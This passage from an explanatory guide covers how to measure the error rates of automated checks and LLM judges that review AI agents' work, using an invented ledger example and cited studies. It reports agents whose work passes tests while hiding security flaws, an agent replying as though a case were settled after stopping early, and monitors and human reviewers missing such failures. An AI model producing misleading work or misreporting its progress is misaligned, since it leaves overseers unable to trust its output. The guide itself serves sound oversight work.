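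Fixed rules cover the first four kinds, and an LLM judge has to catch the rest. A team that saw this table would probably try to write a rule for wrong calculations. It would also have good reason to investigate why the system withheld more than a third of the answers before anyone planted errors in them.

### Why natural errors are harder to catch

The same system did much worse on the mistakes it actually made. It withheld 43.7% of its wrong answers and 35.7% of its right ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Both percentages are approximate because a language model judged which answers were right, but the gap between them and the results on planted mistakes is very large.

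The mixture of mistakes is part of the explanation. The rules worked perfectly against mistakes that the answering model, GPT-5.1, seldom made, such as inventing a table. More often, it wrote a valid query that calculated correctly from the wrong column or definition. *DataTrace* (2026) found the same problem in data pipelines. It compared 258 tests using planted faults with tests using ten real incidents and found no overlap between the families of fault. The real incidents were almost entirely logic mistakes that produced no error message. Ten incidents are a small sample, but they suggest that people plant the faults that are easy to create.

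Natural errors can be harder to catch than planted ones, even in the same material. Mahmud had 12 models review the same 42 hardware designs, once with a single planted fault and once with a real bug. Most of the real bugs came from language models that had written the code. The reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted faults and 28 of 504 real ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted fault, such as a swapped operator, stands out from the correct code around it, whereas a model's bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. If the same ratio held for the invented ledger, a check that accepted 5% of planted errors would accept about 16% of the agent's own, or 62 a day. The ratio for ledgers could be quite different, but the result is a reason to treat a catch rate on planted faults as optimistic.

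Mohammadi's agent also failed in ways that the planted faults hadn't covered. A judge that checked every step flagged 44 of 50 runs in which the tester had made the agent stop too early. When a model drove the agent, it stopped too early in 13 of 60 runs, and the judge flagged 6 of those. In the 7 it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read as if the case were settled. One small model both drove the agent and judged its runs, so the judge may have made the same mistake as the agent.

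The most direct response is to replay real incidents. The company restores the ledger as it stood at the time of the error, submits the same wrong correction, and records whether today's check catches it. This requires old copies of both the ledger and the processor's files, so they are worth saving as soon as somebody discovers an error. The company can replay only the errors that somebody found, and the check is most likely to miss the kinds that have gone unnoticed.

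Another response is to withhold some faults from the people who write the check. In the earlier network experiment, the people who wrote the small program that caught every defect already knew what the defects were. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests research claims against recorded data, counts known and withheld faults separately. Its fixed checker detected all 553 planted faults, including 360 not used to develop it, while two LLM judges detected 342 and 319. For the ledger, an accountant who had no part in writing the rules could choose the withheld faults. Once the rule writers have used one of those faults to improve the check, it no longer counts as withheld, and the accountant has to find another.

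A language model can help create faults that are harder to catch. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a method that gives a model a program and its tests, then asks for a fault those tests won't detect. The same method would work with the ledger check's rules, provided an accountant confirms that the corrections the model writes are wrong.

Planted faults can also leave traces that give them away. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, set five conditions for counting one as evidence:

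- It corresponds to a failure that somebody has documented.
- A trivial detector that knows only how the testers planted it can't find it.
- The altered records otherwise resemble the clean ones.
- The label doesn't depend on the output of any detector.
- A person has confirmed that the fault is real.

The faults they planted didn't meet these conditions. In one set, they made an agent's step depend on an old version of a file, much like a stale exchange rate. The edit broke a regular pattern in the records, and a trivial detector found every case by looking only for that break. They kept the data for diagnosis but drew no conclusions from it. The ledger test could fail in the same way if, for example, the accountant typed the planted rates with two decimal places and the real ones had four.

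### When the tests lack the same condition as the check

A catch rate can also mislead because the tests omit whatever the check omits. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for such cases in code that agents had repaired. They ran seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security-related Python tasks, which produced 1,030 usable runs. They then examined each result at four levels:

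- Level 0: the code has valid syntax.
- Level 1: it passes the available functional tests.
- Level 2: a security scanner finds no serious weakness.
- Level 3: a score for how easily someone could exploit the code, calculated from patterns such as user input reaching a dangerous command, stays below a threshold.

In 252 runs, the code passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or 3. Manual review confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, 131 clear and 39 partial. In one silent failure, the agent had to stop outsiders from injecting commands into a program. It added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

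In 82 of the 170 failures, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it added a protection that an attacker could get around. Bai and colleagues rated 22 of the 170 as critical, so an agent's work could pass the tests and still have critical faults.

They also traced where each failure began. Single agents that went straight to code produced 55 of the 170 failures, and systems with several agents produced the other 115. Of those 115, 31 began in the plan and 56 in the design, before any agent had written code. Another 26 began in the code, and two involved a quality-assurance stage. Most of these multi-agent runs included reviewing agents, but they rarely flagged the weakness. The reviewers seem to have compared the code with the plan, and the plan didn't mention the protection.

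The study shows that a whole class of failure can get through when no test checks for it, and that adding an agent to review the work doesn't reliably help. It doesn't show how often such failures occur in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the tasks for their security content and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model. The 170 also can't provide a catch rate for the tests, because they include only code that passed them.

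In *Agentic loops don't fix lying agents*, the developer gyorgy (2026) describes a smaller case from a tool that sets up cloud servers. An agent wrote code to route web traffic to a customer's services, but the code handled only the first service. It compiled, passed the cloud tool's validation, and worked in a real deployment, but the test project had only one service. The developer's regression test now uses more than one.

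An error of this kind caused an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software to crash Windows computers on July 19, 2024. No AI agent was involved. The update contained matching rules for detecting attacks, which CrowdStrike's own detection engineers develop. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the mechanism.

In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule that could compare up to 21 values with patterns. The software on customers' computers supplied only 20. A program called the Content Validator checked new rules before each release, but it assumed that the software would supply all 21 values.

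The tests didn't reveal the mismatch because all 12 automated test cases used a wildcard for the 21st value. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to read that value. The first rules that CrowdStrike released to customers also used the wildcard and worked without trouble. On July 19, the company released a rule with a specific pattern for the 21st value, and the validator accepted it. The software on customers' computers tried to read a value that didn't exist, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed the system.

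The validator, the tests and the successful earlier releases all supported the same wrong conclusion, and none of them had covered the condition that caused the crash. Listing failure classes from the structure of the data would probably have exposed the problem. The data had 21 fields, so the list would have included a rule that reads each one. A test for each field, run in the software that customers use, would have crashed on the last. CrowdStrike has since added such tests for every field. It also corrected the number of values, added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list of values, and now releases new rules in stages.

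For the invented ledger, the equivalent mistake would be using a verified sample that contains only dollar payments. Check B would score perfectly on that sample, no matter how large it was.

### Failures that nobody has listed

Even a perfect catch rate for every class on the list gives no direct information about classes that aren't on it. Suppose the listed classes make up a share *c* of all wrong corrections, and the check accepts a share *a* of those. The overall false acceptance rate then lies somewhere between

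*ca* and *ca* + (1 − *c*)

If the company had listed only the first four classes in the ledger example, *c* would be 95% and *a* would be 0 for check B. The true rate could be anything from 0 to 5%, and here it is 5%. The company wouldn't know *c*, but could estimate it by recording how many newly discovered errors fit no class on the list. That estimate will probably be too high because the count misses undiscovered errors.

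Broad invariants can catch some unlisted errors because they test the result of a correction, whatever caused the error. If the ledger's total for each currency has to match the bank statement, stale exchange rates may show up even though nobody thought to check for them. But broad rules also reject more correct work. Mohammadi wrote a rule requiring the agent to follow the standard order of steps. It caught all 50 planted faults of a type the original checker couldn't detect, and raised no alarms on clean runs. When a real model drove the agent, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker had passed. Some of those 27 may have contained real faults of that type. But the clean test runs all came from the same script, so they could hardly have shown how many harmless variations the rule would reject.

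A broad rule can lower the scores of many correct answers and provide almost no information about which answers are wrong. The database system that Venkat and Anjali studied capped the score of any answer that contained an unsupported claim, even in a side comment. The cap applied to 30% of answers, and 71.9% of those were right, compared with 72.9% of all answers.

Anomaly detection compares a proposal with past ones and flags whatever looks unusual. It would flag a $40,000 reversal for a customer who normally spends $100. It would probably miss a week-old exchange rate, which might change the amount by only 1%. Whether a result is suspicious also depends on the data. In Venkat and Anjali's first set of questions, answers from queries that returned no rows were right only 6.5% of the time, so they proposed treating an empty result as a warning. In a second set, such answers were right 73%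 of the time.

A related method asks the agent for the same correction several times and treats disagreement as a warning. On their second set of questions, Venkat and Anjali replaced the system's score with a rule that relied mainly on agreement among five attempts. The new rule withheld 8.8% of right answers, down from 49.0%, but it also withheld fewer of the wrong ones, 35.6% instead of 54.8%. Checking for agreement can't expose a consistent mistake, such as when an agent reads the same stale rate every time and gives the same wrong amount in all five attempts.

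The most cautious option is to reject anything unlike the cases the company has tested. As an emergency measure, CrowdStrike changed its validator to accept only wildcards for the 21st value, which restricted new rules to the condition its tests had covered. Suppose 300 of the ledger agent's 10,000 daily corrections involve foreign currencies, and the company has never tested the check on such corrections. Holding all 300 for an accountant would stop the 20 stale rates, but it would also hold 280 right corrections and raise the false rejection rate from 2% to almost 5%. This drawback can be temporary, unlike that of a broad rule. An engineer can write the rule about dates, and an accountant can plant stale rates in euro payments to test it. If the check catches them, the company can stop holding euro corrections while it works on the next currency.

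## Measuring how often the check errs, and when to measure again

Tests with planted faults usually overstate how well a check works in practice. To estimate the real error rates, the company has to take corrections the agent actually proposed, find out which were right, and compare those findings with the check's results.

### Labelling accepted work as well as rejected work

In the invented ledger example, people already review the corrections that the check rejects. If accountants went through all 572 of a day's rejections, they would find that 192 were right and 380 were wrong. They could then estimate the false rejection rate by counting all 9,428 accepted corrections as right, since almost all of them are. Dividing 192 by 192 + 9,428 gives 2.0%.

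The rejections contain no information about false acceptances, however. The accountants would find the same 380 wrong corrections whether the check had let 20 others through or 2,000. They therefore also have to label a random sample of the accepted corrections. Write *N* for the number accepted, *n* for the size of the sample, *x* for the wrong corrections in the sample and *w* for the wrong ones among the rejections. The estimated false acceptance rate is

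(*xN*/*n*) / (*xN*/*n* + *w*)

A sample of 1,000 accepted corrections will contain about 2 wrong ones on average. If it contains exactly 2, the estimate is 19 wrong corrections a day and a false acceptance rate of 4.7%, close to the true 5%. But a count of 2 is too small to give a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in at least 95% of samples, runs from about 2 to 68 wrong corrections a day, or a false acceptance rate of 0.6% to 15%. About one sample in eight would contain no wrong corrections. At five minutes per label, the accountants would need 83 hours to label the sample.

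The people labelling corrections should also wait for the processor's later files before they start, or they will approve the removal of late payments just as the check did. They should label accepted and rejected corrections in one mixed queue, without seeing the check's verdicts, so that the verdicts don't influence their labels.

### Sampling risky corrections more heavily

The accountants can find more errors with the same effort if they look where errors are likely. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,428 accepted corrections have some warning sign, such as a foreign currency, a large amount or a judge's score close to the limit, and that these 1,000 contain 18 of the 20 wrong ones. If the accountants label 500 corrections with a warning sign and 500 without, they will find about 9 wrong ones, compared with about 2 if they label 1,000 at random.

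They can't report that 9 in 1,000 accepted corrections are wrong, because that would imply about 85 a day. Each wrong correction they find has to count for all the corrections it represents. They labelled half of the risky group, so a wrong one found there counts as 2. They labelled 500 of the other 8,428, so a wrong one found there counts as about 17. In general, if π is the chance that a given correction was in the sample,

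estimated wrong corrections accepted = the sum of 1/π over the wrong ones found

On average this gives the right answer, 20 wrong corrections a day. The estimate's typical error falls from about 13 a day to 7, although the accountants label no more corrections than before.

Every accepted correction needs some chance of being in the sample. If the accountants labelled only the risky group, they would never find the 2 wrong corrections outside it, and they wouldn't notice if that number grew to 50. Labelling very few of the ordinary corrections is almost as bad. If they labelled 950 risky corrections and 50 ordinary ones, a single wrong correction among the 50 would count as 169, so the estimate would jump from one sample to the next.

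In most samples, none of the 500 ordinary corrections will be wrong. The accountants then need to know how many of the ordinary corrections they didn't label could still be wrong.

### What zero misses can establish

If a check misses a share *m* of faults, the chance that it catches *n* of them in a row is (1 − *m*)^*n*. A miss rate high enough to make that chance less than 5% is implausible after a perfect result. The highest miss rate that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is therefore

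*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. The last column applies this limit to the invented agent's 400 wrong corrections a day.

| Faults tested, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as | Wrong corrections that could pass, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 104 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 19 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.4 |

A single miss among the 300 would raise the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%.

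The same formula applies to the accountants' sample. If they find no wrong corrections among 500 ordinary ones, the error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 50 wrong corrections a day with no warning sign. The weighted sample gives a good estimate on average, but it can't rule out an error rate this high.

The formula assumes that the tested faults are drawn independently from the faults the company cares about. Three hundred corrections that each have two digits swapped test little more than one rule. If the 300 are spread evenly over five classes, each class has only 60 faults and a limit of 4.9%. The formula also fails if engineers have already used the same 300 faults to improve the check.

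### Choosing a threshold by cost

Many checks, including most LLM judges, can return a score instead of a plain yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the check accepts. To choose it, the company needs to know how much harm each kind of error does.

Suppose a wrong entry in the example ledger costs $500 on average, including the apology to the customer, and a needless rejection costs $4 in staff time. The company measures how often the check errs at four thresholds.

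| Threshold (invented) | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Daily cost of wrong entries | Daily cost of needless rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10% | 0.5% | $20,000 | $192 | $20,192 |
| Current | 5% | 2% | $10,000 | $768 | $10,768 |
| Strict | 2% | 8% | $4,000 | $3,072 | $7,072 |
| Very strict | 1% | 20% | $2,000 | $7,680 | $9,680 |

Moving from the current threshold to the strict one quadruples the false rejection rate but saves $3,696 a day. It adds 576 needless rejections and prevents 12 wrong entries, or 48 rejections for each entry prevented. A wrong entry costs 125 times as much as a needless rejection, so a stricter threshold saves money if it adds fewer than 125 needless rejections for each wrong entry it prevents. The next step up would add 288, so the company should stop at the strict threshold.

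The saving depends on rates that the company has only estimated. If the strict threshold accepts 4% of wrong corrections instead of 2%, the total becomes $11,072, which is higher than the current total. The break-even point is about 3.8%. To be 95% confident of staying below it, the company would need to test the strict threshold on about 400 corrections known to be wrong and see it accept no more than 8. It should also choose the threshold on one set of labelled corrections and measure it on another, because the threshold that looks best on one set usually looks a little better there, by chance, than it really is.

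A single threshold treats all corrections as equally costly to get wrong. If the score is the probability *q* that a correction is wrong, the company can set a separate limit for each one. Accepting it has an expected cost of *q* times the loss *L* from a wrong entry, and rejecting it an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost *D* of a needless rejection. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

*q* > *D* / (*L* + *D*)

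When a mistake would cost $500, the check should reject anything with more than a 0.8% chance of being wrong. For a small correction where a mistake would cost $20, the limit is 17%.

This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 0.8% of the corrections to which it assigns a 0.8% chance of being wrong are in fact wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) reports average gaps of 2 to 18 percentage points between the scores of several model judges and the true frequencies, so even the best judge was too imprecise for a limit of 0.8%. For the large corrections, it is safer to base the threshold on measured error rates than on the judge's own probabilities.

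### Putting a limit on false alarms

A team using a perfectly calibrated score can still misjudge how often it will make a particular kind of error. Sadhuka and colleagues give an invented example of 100,000 agent runs. The score gives 99,000 of them a 0.5% chance of success, and 495 of those succeed. It gives the other 1,000 a 50% chance, and 500 succeed. A team that wants to limit false alarms to 1% of successful runs might stop every run whose chance of success is 1% or less. It would then stop 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half, though that might still be a sensible decision on cost.

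Their method, e-valuator, sets the threshold so that the limit does hold. It takes the scores that an existing judge gives after each step of an agent's run and decides whether to stop the run early. It works like this:

1. The team collects runs whose outcome it knows, along with the judge's score after every step, and splits them at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, it fits a simple statistical model for each step, which uses the scores so far to estimate the probability *g* that the run will succeed. It converts this into a ratio, *M* = (1 − *g*)/*g* × *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of all runs that succeed. *M* measures how much more common these scores are in failing runs than in successful ones.
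3. On the second half, it looks only at the successful runs and records the highest *M* that each one reached. It sets the threshold so that few of these peaks exceed it, with a margin for the limited size of the sample.
4. In use, the software recalculates *M* after every step and stops the run as soon as *M* passes the threshold.

In the ledger example, 96% of corrections are right. If the scores after the agent's third step suggest a 90% chance of success, *M* is (0.1/0.9) × (0.96/0.04), or 2.7, which means such scores are 2.7 times as common when the correction is wrong as when it is right. The team uses the peaks because a threshold that is safe for one step may not be safe for a run of 20 steps, which has 20 chances to set off the alarm.

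The team chooses a limit α on false alarms and a small probability δ that an unlucky calibration lets them exceed it. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs will ever set off the alarm. This requires *n* successful runs in the second half, where (1 − *α*)^*n* is at most *δ*, the same calculation as for zero misses. A 2% limit at 95% confidence needs 149 right corrections, which are easy to collect. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never stops a run.

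The guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but it assumes that future successful runs are independent draws from the same distribution as those in the calibration set. It no longer holds if a new model or a new kind of payment changes the scores.

The researchers tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and general-knowledge or medical questions. These are the results for one set, HotpotQA, with the limit on false alarms at 40%:

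| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own score as the threshold | 60% | 84% |
| The same score with a guaranteed threshold | 12% | 36% |
| e-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within the limit and caught more than twice as many failures as the simpler method that also stayed within it. On a set of mathematics problems, using E-valuator to stop bad runs early saved 16% of the agent's computation, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49% because it also stopped some good runs.

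Limiting false alarms doesn't limit missed failures. In the HotpotQA test, e-valuator missed 22% of the failing runs. At the same rates, a check on the invented ledger would accept 88 wrong corrections and stop nearly 3,000 right ones every day. A check that never rejects anything has no false alarms, so a vendor could meet a guarantee about false alarms even if all 400 wrong corrections reached the ledger.

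Sadhuka and colleagues mention in a footnote that a team can swap the two hypotheses to control missed failures instead. The software would then clear a run only when the scores were strong enough evidence of success. This suits a gate that blocks by default, but calibration then requires failing runs, which are scarce. A 5% limit on missed failures at 95% confidence requires 59 wrong corrections, and a 1% limit requires 299. If the company adds planted faults to make up the shortfall, the guarantee will cover faults like those, not the agent's own mistakes.

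### When the labels are wrong

All of these calculations treat the labels as correct, but many labels were wrong in SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of coding agents. It contains 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests determine whether an agent has fixed each one. Three software experts had reviewed every task before the benchmark was released in 2024.

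In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test file imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed.
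- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI picked the tasks where it expected trouble, much as the accountants oversample risky corrections, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit does show that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall some of the tasks or their solutions from its training data, so some passes may reflect memory instead of skill. The ledger company has a similar reason to keep its verified sample where neither the agent nor the people who write its instructions can copy from it.

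OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Researchers assisted by AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, while engineers working separately counted 249. The two groups differed most over tests that covered too little and could pass an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the assisted researchers did so in 4.1%. The labels thus erred in both directions, and careful reviewers disagreed about how often.

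Small labelling errors badly distort a count of something rare. Suppose the ledger's accountants mark 1% of right corrections as wrong. Among the 9,428 accepted corrections, they would count 94 right ones as errors, on top of the 20 real errors, and the false acceptance rate would appear to be 23% instead of 5%. A sample of 1,000 accepted corrections would contain only about 12 marked as wrong, so a second accountant can recheck all of those in about an hour.

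Errors that the accountants miss are harder to deal with, because nobody rechecks a correction that looks right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find mistakes in the work of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a technology company.

In the first study, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three different summaries of what the agent had done. They recognised wrong answers between 39% and 65% of the time, depending on the summary. Many who accepted a wrong answer said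 the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the last study, the researchers built a better display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions with links to the evidence. Participants correctly judged whether answers were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% on the old display, a difference too small to mean much. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 on the old display. The exact percentages aren't reliable, because there were so few participants and each summary was tested on a different set of tasks. Still, the studies give good reason to doubt labels from someone who has only read an agent's log and found it plausible.

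Accountants who miss errors at random make the sample less informative but don't necessarily distort the false acceptance rate. If they miss 30% of the wrong corrections among both the accepted and the rejected, both counts shrink by the same proportion and the rate stays at 5%. They do distort the rate if they tend to miss the same errors as the check. If they miss half of the 20 wrong corrections it accepted and none of the 380 it rejected, the rate will appear to be 2.6%.

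The accountants should therefore work out the right correction from the bank statements and the processor's files before they look at the agent's draft. The company can also add corrections it knows are wrong to their queue, without telling them which, and record how many they catch. If they catch only 60% of the kind that the check accepts, the company needs to divide the number of such errors they found in the sample by 0.6.

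### When to measure again

A check's error rate depends on the agent and the data it was measured on. Suppose the company replaces the example agent's model with a better one, and its wrong corrections fall from 400 a day to 100. The new agent no longer makes the obvious mistakes, and the check accepts 20% of the subtler ones that remain. That lets 20 wrong corrections a day reach the ledger, as many as before. Some evidence suggests that stronger models generally get a larger share of their wrong answers past fixed checks.

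The change would look like a success in the company's own statistics, because daily rejections would fall from 572 to 278. Rejections may also barely change when a check starts accepting many more wrong corrections. In the earlier example, when stale exchange rates rose from 20 a day to 200, check B accepted ten times as many wrong corrections, but its daily rejections would have fallen only from 572 to 568.

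Routine sampling is slow to reveal such changes. If the accountants label 100 randomly chosen accepted corrections every day, they will find about 6 wrong ones in a month, or about 13 if the number of wrong entries doubles. These counts vary so much by chance that an alarm set to go off falsely in 3% of months would detect the doubling within a month only about 60% of the time. The company shouldn't wait for the monthly sample when it knows that something has changed.

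| What changed (invented ledger example) | What may happen to the error rates | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The check's model, instructions or rules | The check gives different verdicts on the same corrections | Run the new check on all the old labelled corrections and compare |
| The agent's model or instructions | The agent makes different mistakes, and perhaps fewer but subtler ones | Label new corrections, because the old ones came from the old agent |
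| The structure of the data, such as a new field for tax | Rules read the wrong field, or skip one | Plant a fault in every new or altered field, then label a sample |
| The mix of data, such as sales in a new country | A rare class of error becomes common | Reweight the rates for each class, and test any new class |

A change to the check takes the least work to investigate, because the labels already exist. It is also easy to measure precisely, because the old and new versions judge the same corrections and only those they disagree on need attention. Running the labelled set every night will also reveal unannounced changes, such as a vendor's update to the judge's model. It won't reveal a change in the agent, because the corrections in the set stay the same.

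The old rate is not evidence of how often the check errs under the new arrangement. Until the new measurement is complete, the company can send more corrections to people, or it can label the new agent's corrections while the old agent still does most of the work.

### How aviation and banking treat unreviewed software

Long before AI agents existed, other industries had to decide when they could rely on software without reviewing its output. Aviation has an especially strict process for this, called tool qualification, which establishes that a program used to write or test aircraft software is fit for the job. A standard called DO-330 covers how to do this. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as an acceptable way to meet its requirements, though not the only one.

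*Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper by a user group called the Forum for Aeronautical Software, says roughly that a developer must qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required step, unless something independent of the tool verifies its output. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* adds that other tools can do some of this verification.

The effort then depends on what the tool could do wrong. A tool that writes code for the most critical systems could introduce an error, so it must meet 76 objectives. A tool that only tests code can fail to detect an error but can't create one, so it usually has to meet just 14, none of which requires evidence of how the tool was built. The requirements become stricter if a developer of critical software also uses the test tool's results to justify dropping another kind of verification.

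The invented ledger agent resembles the tool that writes code, and the check resembles the tool that tests it. The check would need to be qualified, but the agent wouldn't, as long as the check verified everything the agent did. The lighter requirements would be enough if the company used the check only to replace the accountants' review of each correction. If the company also cancelled the month-end reconciliation because the check seemed so good, stricter requirements would apply, because the check doesn't do that reconciliation.

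An LLM judge fits this scheme badly. According to another paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a developer may have to state how they ensure that a tool is deterministic, but the audit of the MCP-Atlas benchmark found that a judge can give different verdicts on the same answer.

American banks work under looser guidance, which regulators revised in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, covers the statistical models that banks use, for example, to estimate losses. It describes three parts of validation: checking whether the model's design makes sense, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it as products, customers and markets change. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank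 to get things changed.

| | Aviation tool qualification | US bank guidance |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The tool replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output | The bank uses a complex statistical model, especially in important business |
| What determines the effort | The kind of error the tool could cause and how critical the aircraft software is | The model's complexity, how much depends on it and what it is for |
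| Use before the work is complete | Not until the tool is qualified, if the developer wants to rely on it | Possible if the need is urgent, with limits or closer monitoring |
| When to look again | After a change to the tool or the environment in which it runs | Continuously, as far as the model's importance warrants |
| Force | One accepted way to show that software meets the rules | Advisory; departing from it does not in itself draw criticism from supervisors |

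The bank guidance would not cover either part of the ledger check. It excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, such as the fixed rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as the judge, as too new and fast-changing. The Federal Reserve lets each bank choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies intend to request information about AI models, including agents.

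Even so, the bank approach suits an LLM judge better than the aviation one. A team can qualify a fixed rule once and rely on it until somebody changes the rule or its surroundings. But to know how often a judge errs this month, the team has to compare a sample of this month's verdicts with what turned out to be true.

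## How check errors accumulate when the agent retries or repairs

The invented ledger check rejects 572 corrections a day, and so far each one has had a single chance to pass. In a loop, the rejected corrections go back to the agent. It can retry, looking up the payments again and drafting a new correction from scratch, or it can repair the rejected draft by changing whatever it thinks caused the rejection. Either way, a wrong correction gets more chances to pass. Repair can also spoil a correct draft that the check wrongly rejected.

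### Fresh attempts and their ceiling

Suppose the loop stops at the first draft the check accepts, and every attempt has the same odds whatever happened before. In this section, write *a* for the chance that an attempt is right and the check accepts it, and *s* for the chance that the check accepts it, right or wrong. To succeed on the third attempt, the loop needs two rejections, with a chance of (1 − *s*)², followed by a right draft that the check accepts, with a chance of *a*. Adding up these chances for every attempt from the first to the *N*th gives

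success = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor, *a*/*s*, is the share of accepted attempts that are right, and more attempts don't change it. The second factor is the chance that the check accepts anything within *N* attempts, and it approaches 1 as the loop goes on. The loop's success rate therefore has a ceiling of *a*/*s*, which is 100% only if the check never accepts wrong work.

In the ledger example, *a* is 0.96 × 0.98, or 0.9408, and *s* is 0.9428, so the ceiling is 99.8%. With up to ten attempts, the loop practically reaches it, and about 21 wrong corrections a day enter the ledger instead of 20. On these assumptions retries are well worth using, since they settle nearly all of the 572 rejected corrections and add only about one wrong entry.

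But the calculation assumes that the agent has a 96% chance of getting every correction right, even one it has just got wrong. An agent that misreads a late payment on the first attempt will probably misread it on the tenth. In the extreme case, the agent always fails on the same 400 corrections and always succeeds on the other 9,600. For those 400, *a* is 0 and so is the ceiling. If the check has an independent 5% chance of accepting each wrong attempt, the chance that it accepts one within ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, so about 160 wrong corrections a day would pass.

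The check may instead return the same verdict every time, as a fixed rule does when it gets the same draft again. Then only the original 20 pass, however long the loop runs.

| Attempts allowed (invented ledger example) | Wrong entries a day if all corrections are equally hard | If the agent always fails on the same 400 and the check judges afresh | If the agent always fails on the same 400 and the check repeats its verdict |
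|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 21 | 39 | 20 |
| 3 | 21 | 57 | 20 |
| 5 | 21 | 90 | 20 |
| 10 | 21 | 160 | 20 |

The agent and the check have the same one-pass error rates in all three columns, so those rates alone don't determine how often the loop errs. The company also needs to know how often the agent repeats a failure and how often the check repeats a verdict. It can measure the first by rerunning the agent on corrections it got wrong, and the second by resubmitting some of the old drafts to the check.

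In the worst column, the second attempt recovers 188 of the 192 right corrections that the check had rejected. That leaves 4 right corrections and 361 wrong ones in the loop, so further attempts mainly give wrong corrections another chance to pass the check. Even the second attempt loses money at the costs assumed earlier, $500 for a wrong entry and $4 for a needless rejection. It saves about $750 in staff time but adds 19 wrong entries, which cost $9,500.

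### Evidence that hard cases stay hard

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) first argued that an imperfect check limits how much retries can improve accuracy. At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on short programming tasks, using each task's original tests as the check and a much larger set of tests as ground truth. Even with unlimited attempts, several weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of their programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

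They also found that the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones rose with the number of attempts. This happens because the easy tasks pass the check early and aren't retried. By the tenth attempt, mostly hard tasks remain, and on those an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. The model itself has no memory of its earlier attempts and doesn't get worse at the task.

The researchers then scored each correct program as 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the check, and looked for the number of attempts with the best average score. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was zero. A limit that suits one agent may not suit another, because the share of wrong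 programs rose steeply with more attempts for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends the argument to tasks of unequal difficulty, to several models working on the same task and to repeated calls to the same check. It uses public results from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and software repair, covering 26 models and 175 agent systems. The results show that assuming equal difficulty can overstate the benefit of retrying. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model, had an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 mathematics problems. If the problems were equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Its measured success rates on the individual problems imply 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

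Giving retries to a different model helps less than one would expect, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Combining Llama with Gemma-7B, a model from another developer, would have added 5 percentage points if their failures were unrelated, but it added 1.6. Among 500 real software bugs, there were 26 that none of the 175 agent systems fixed.

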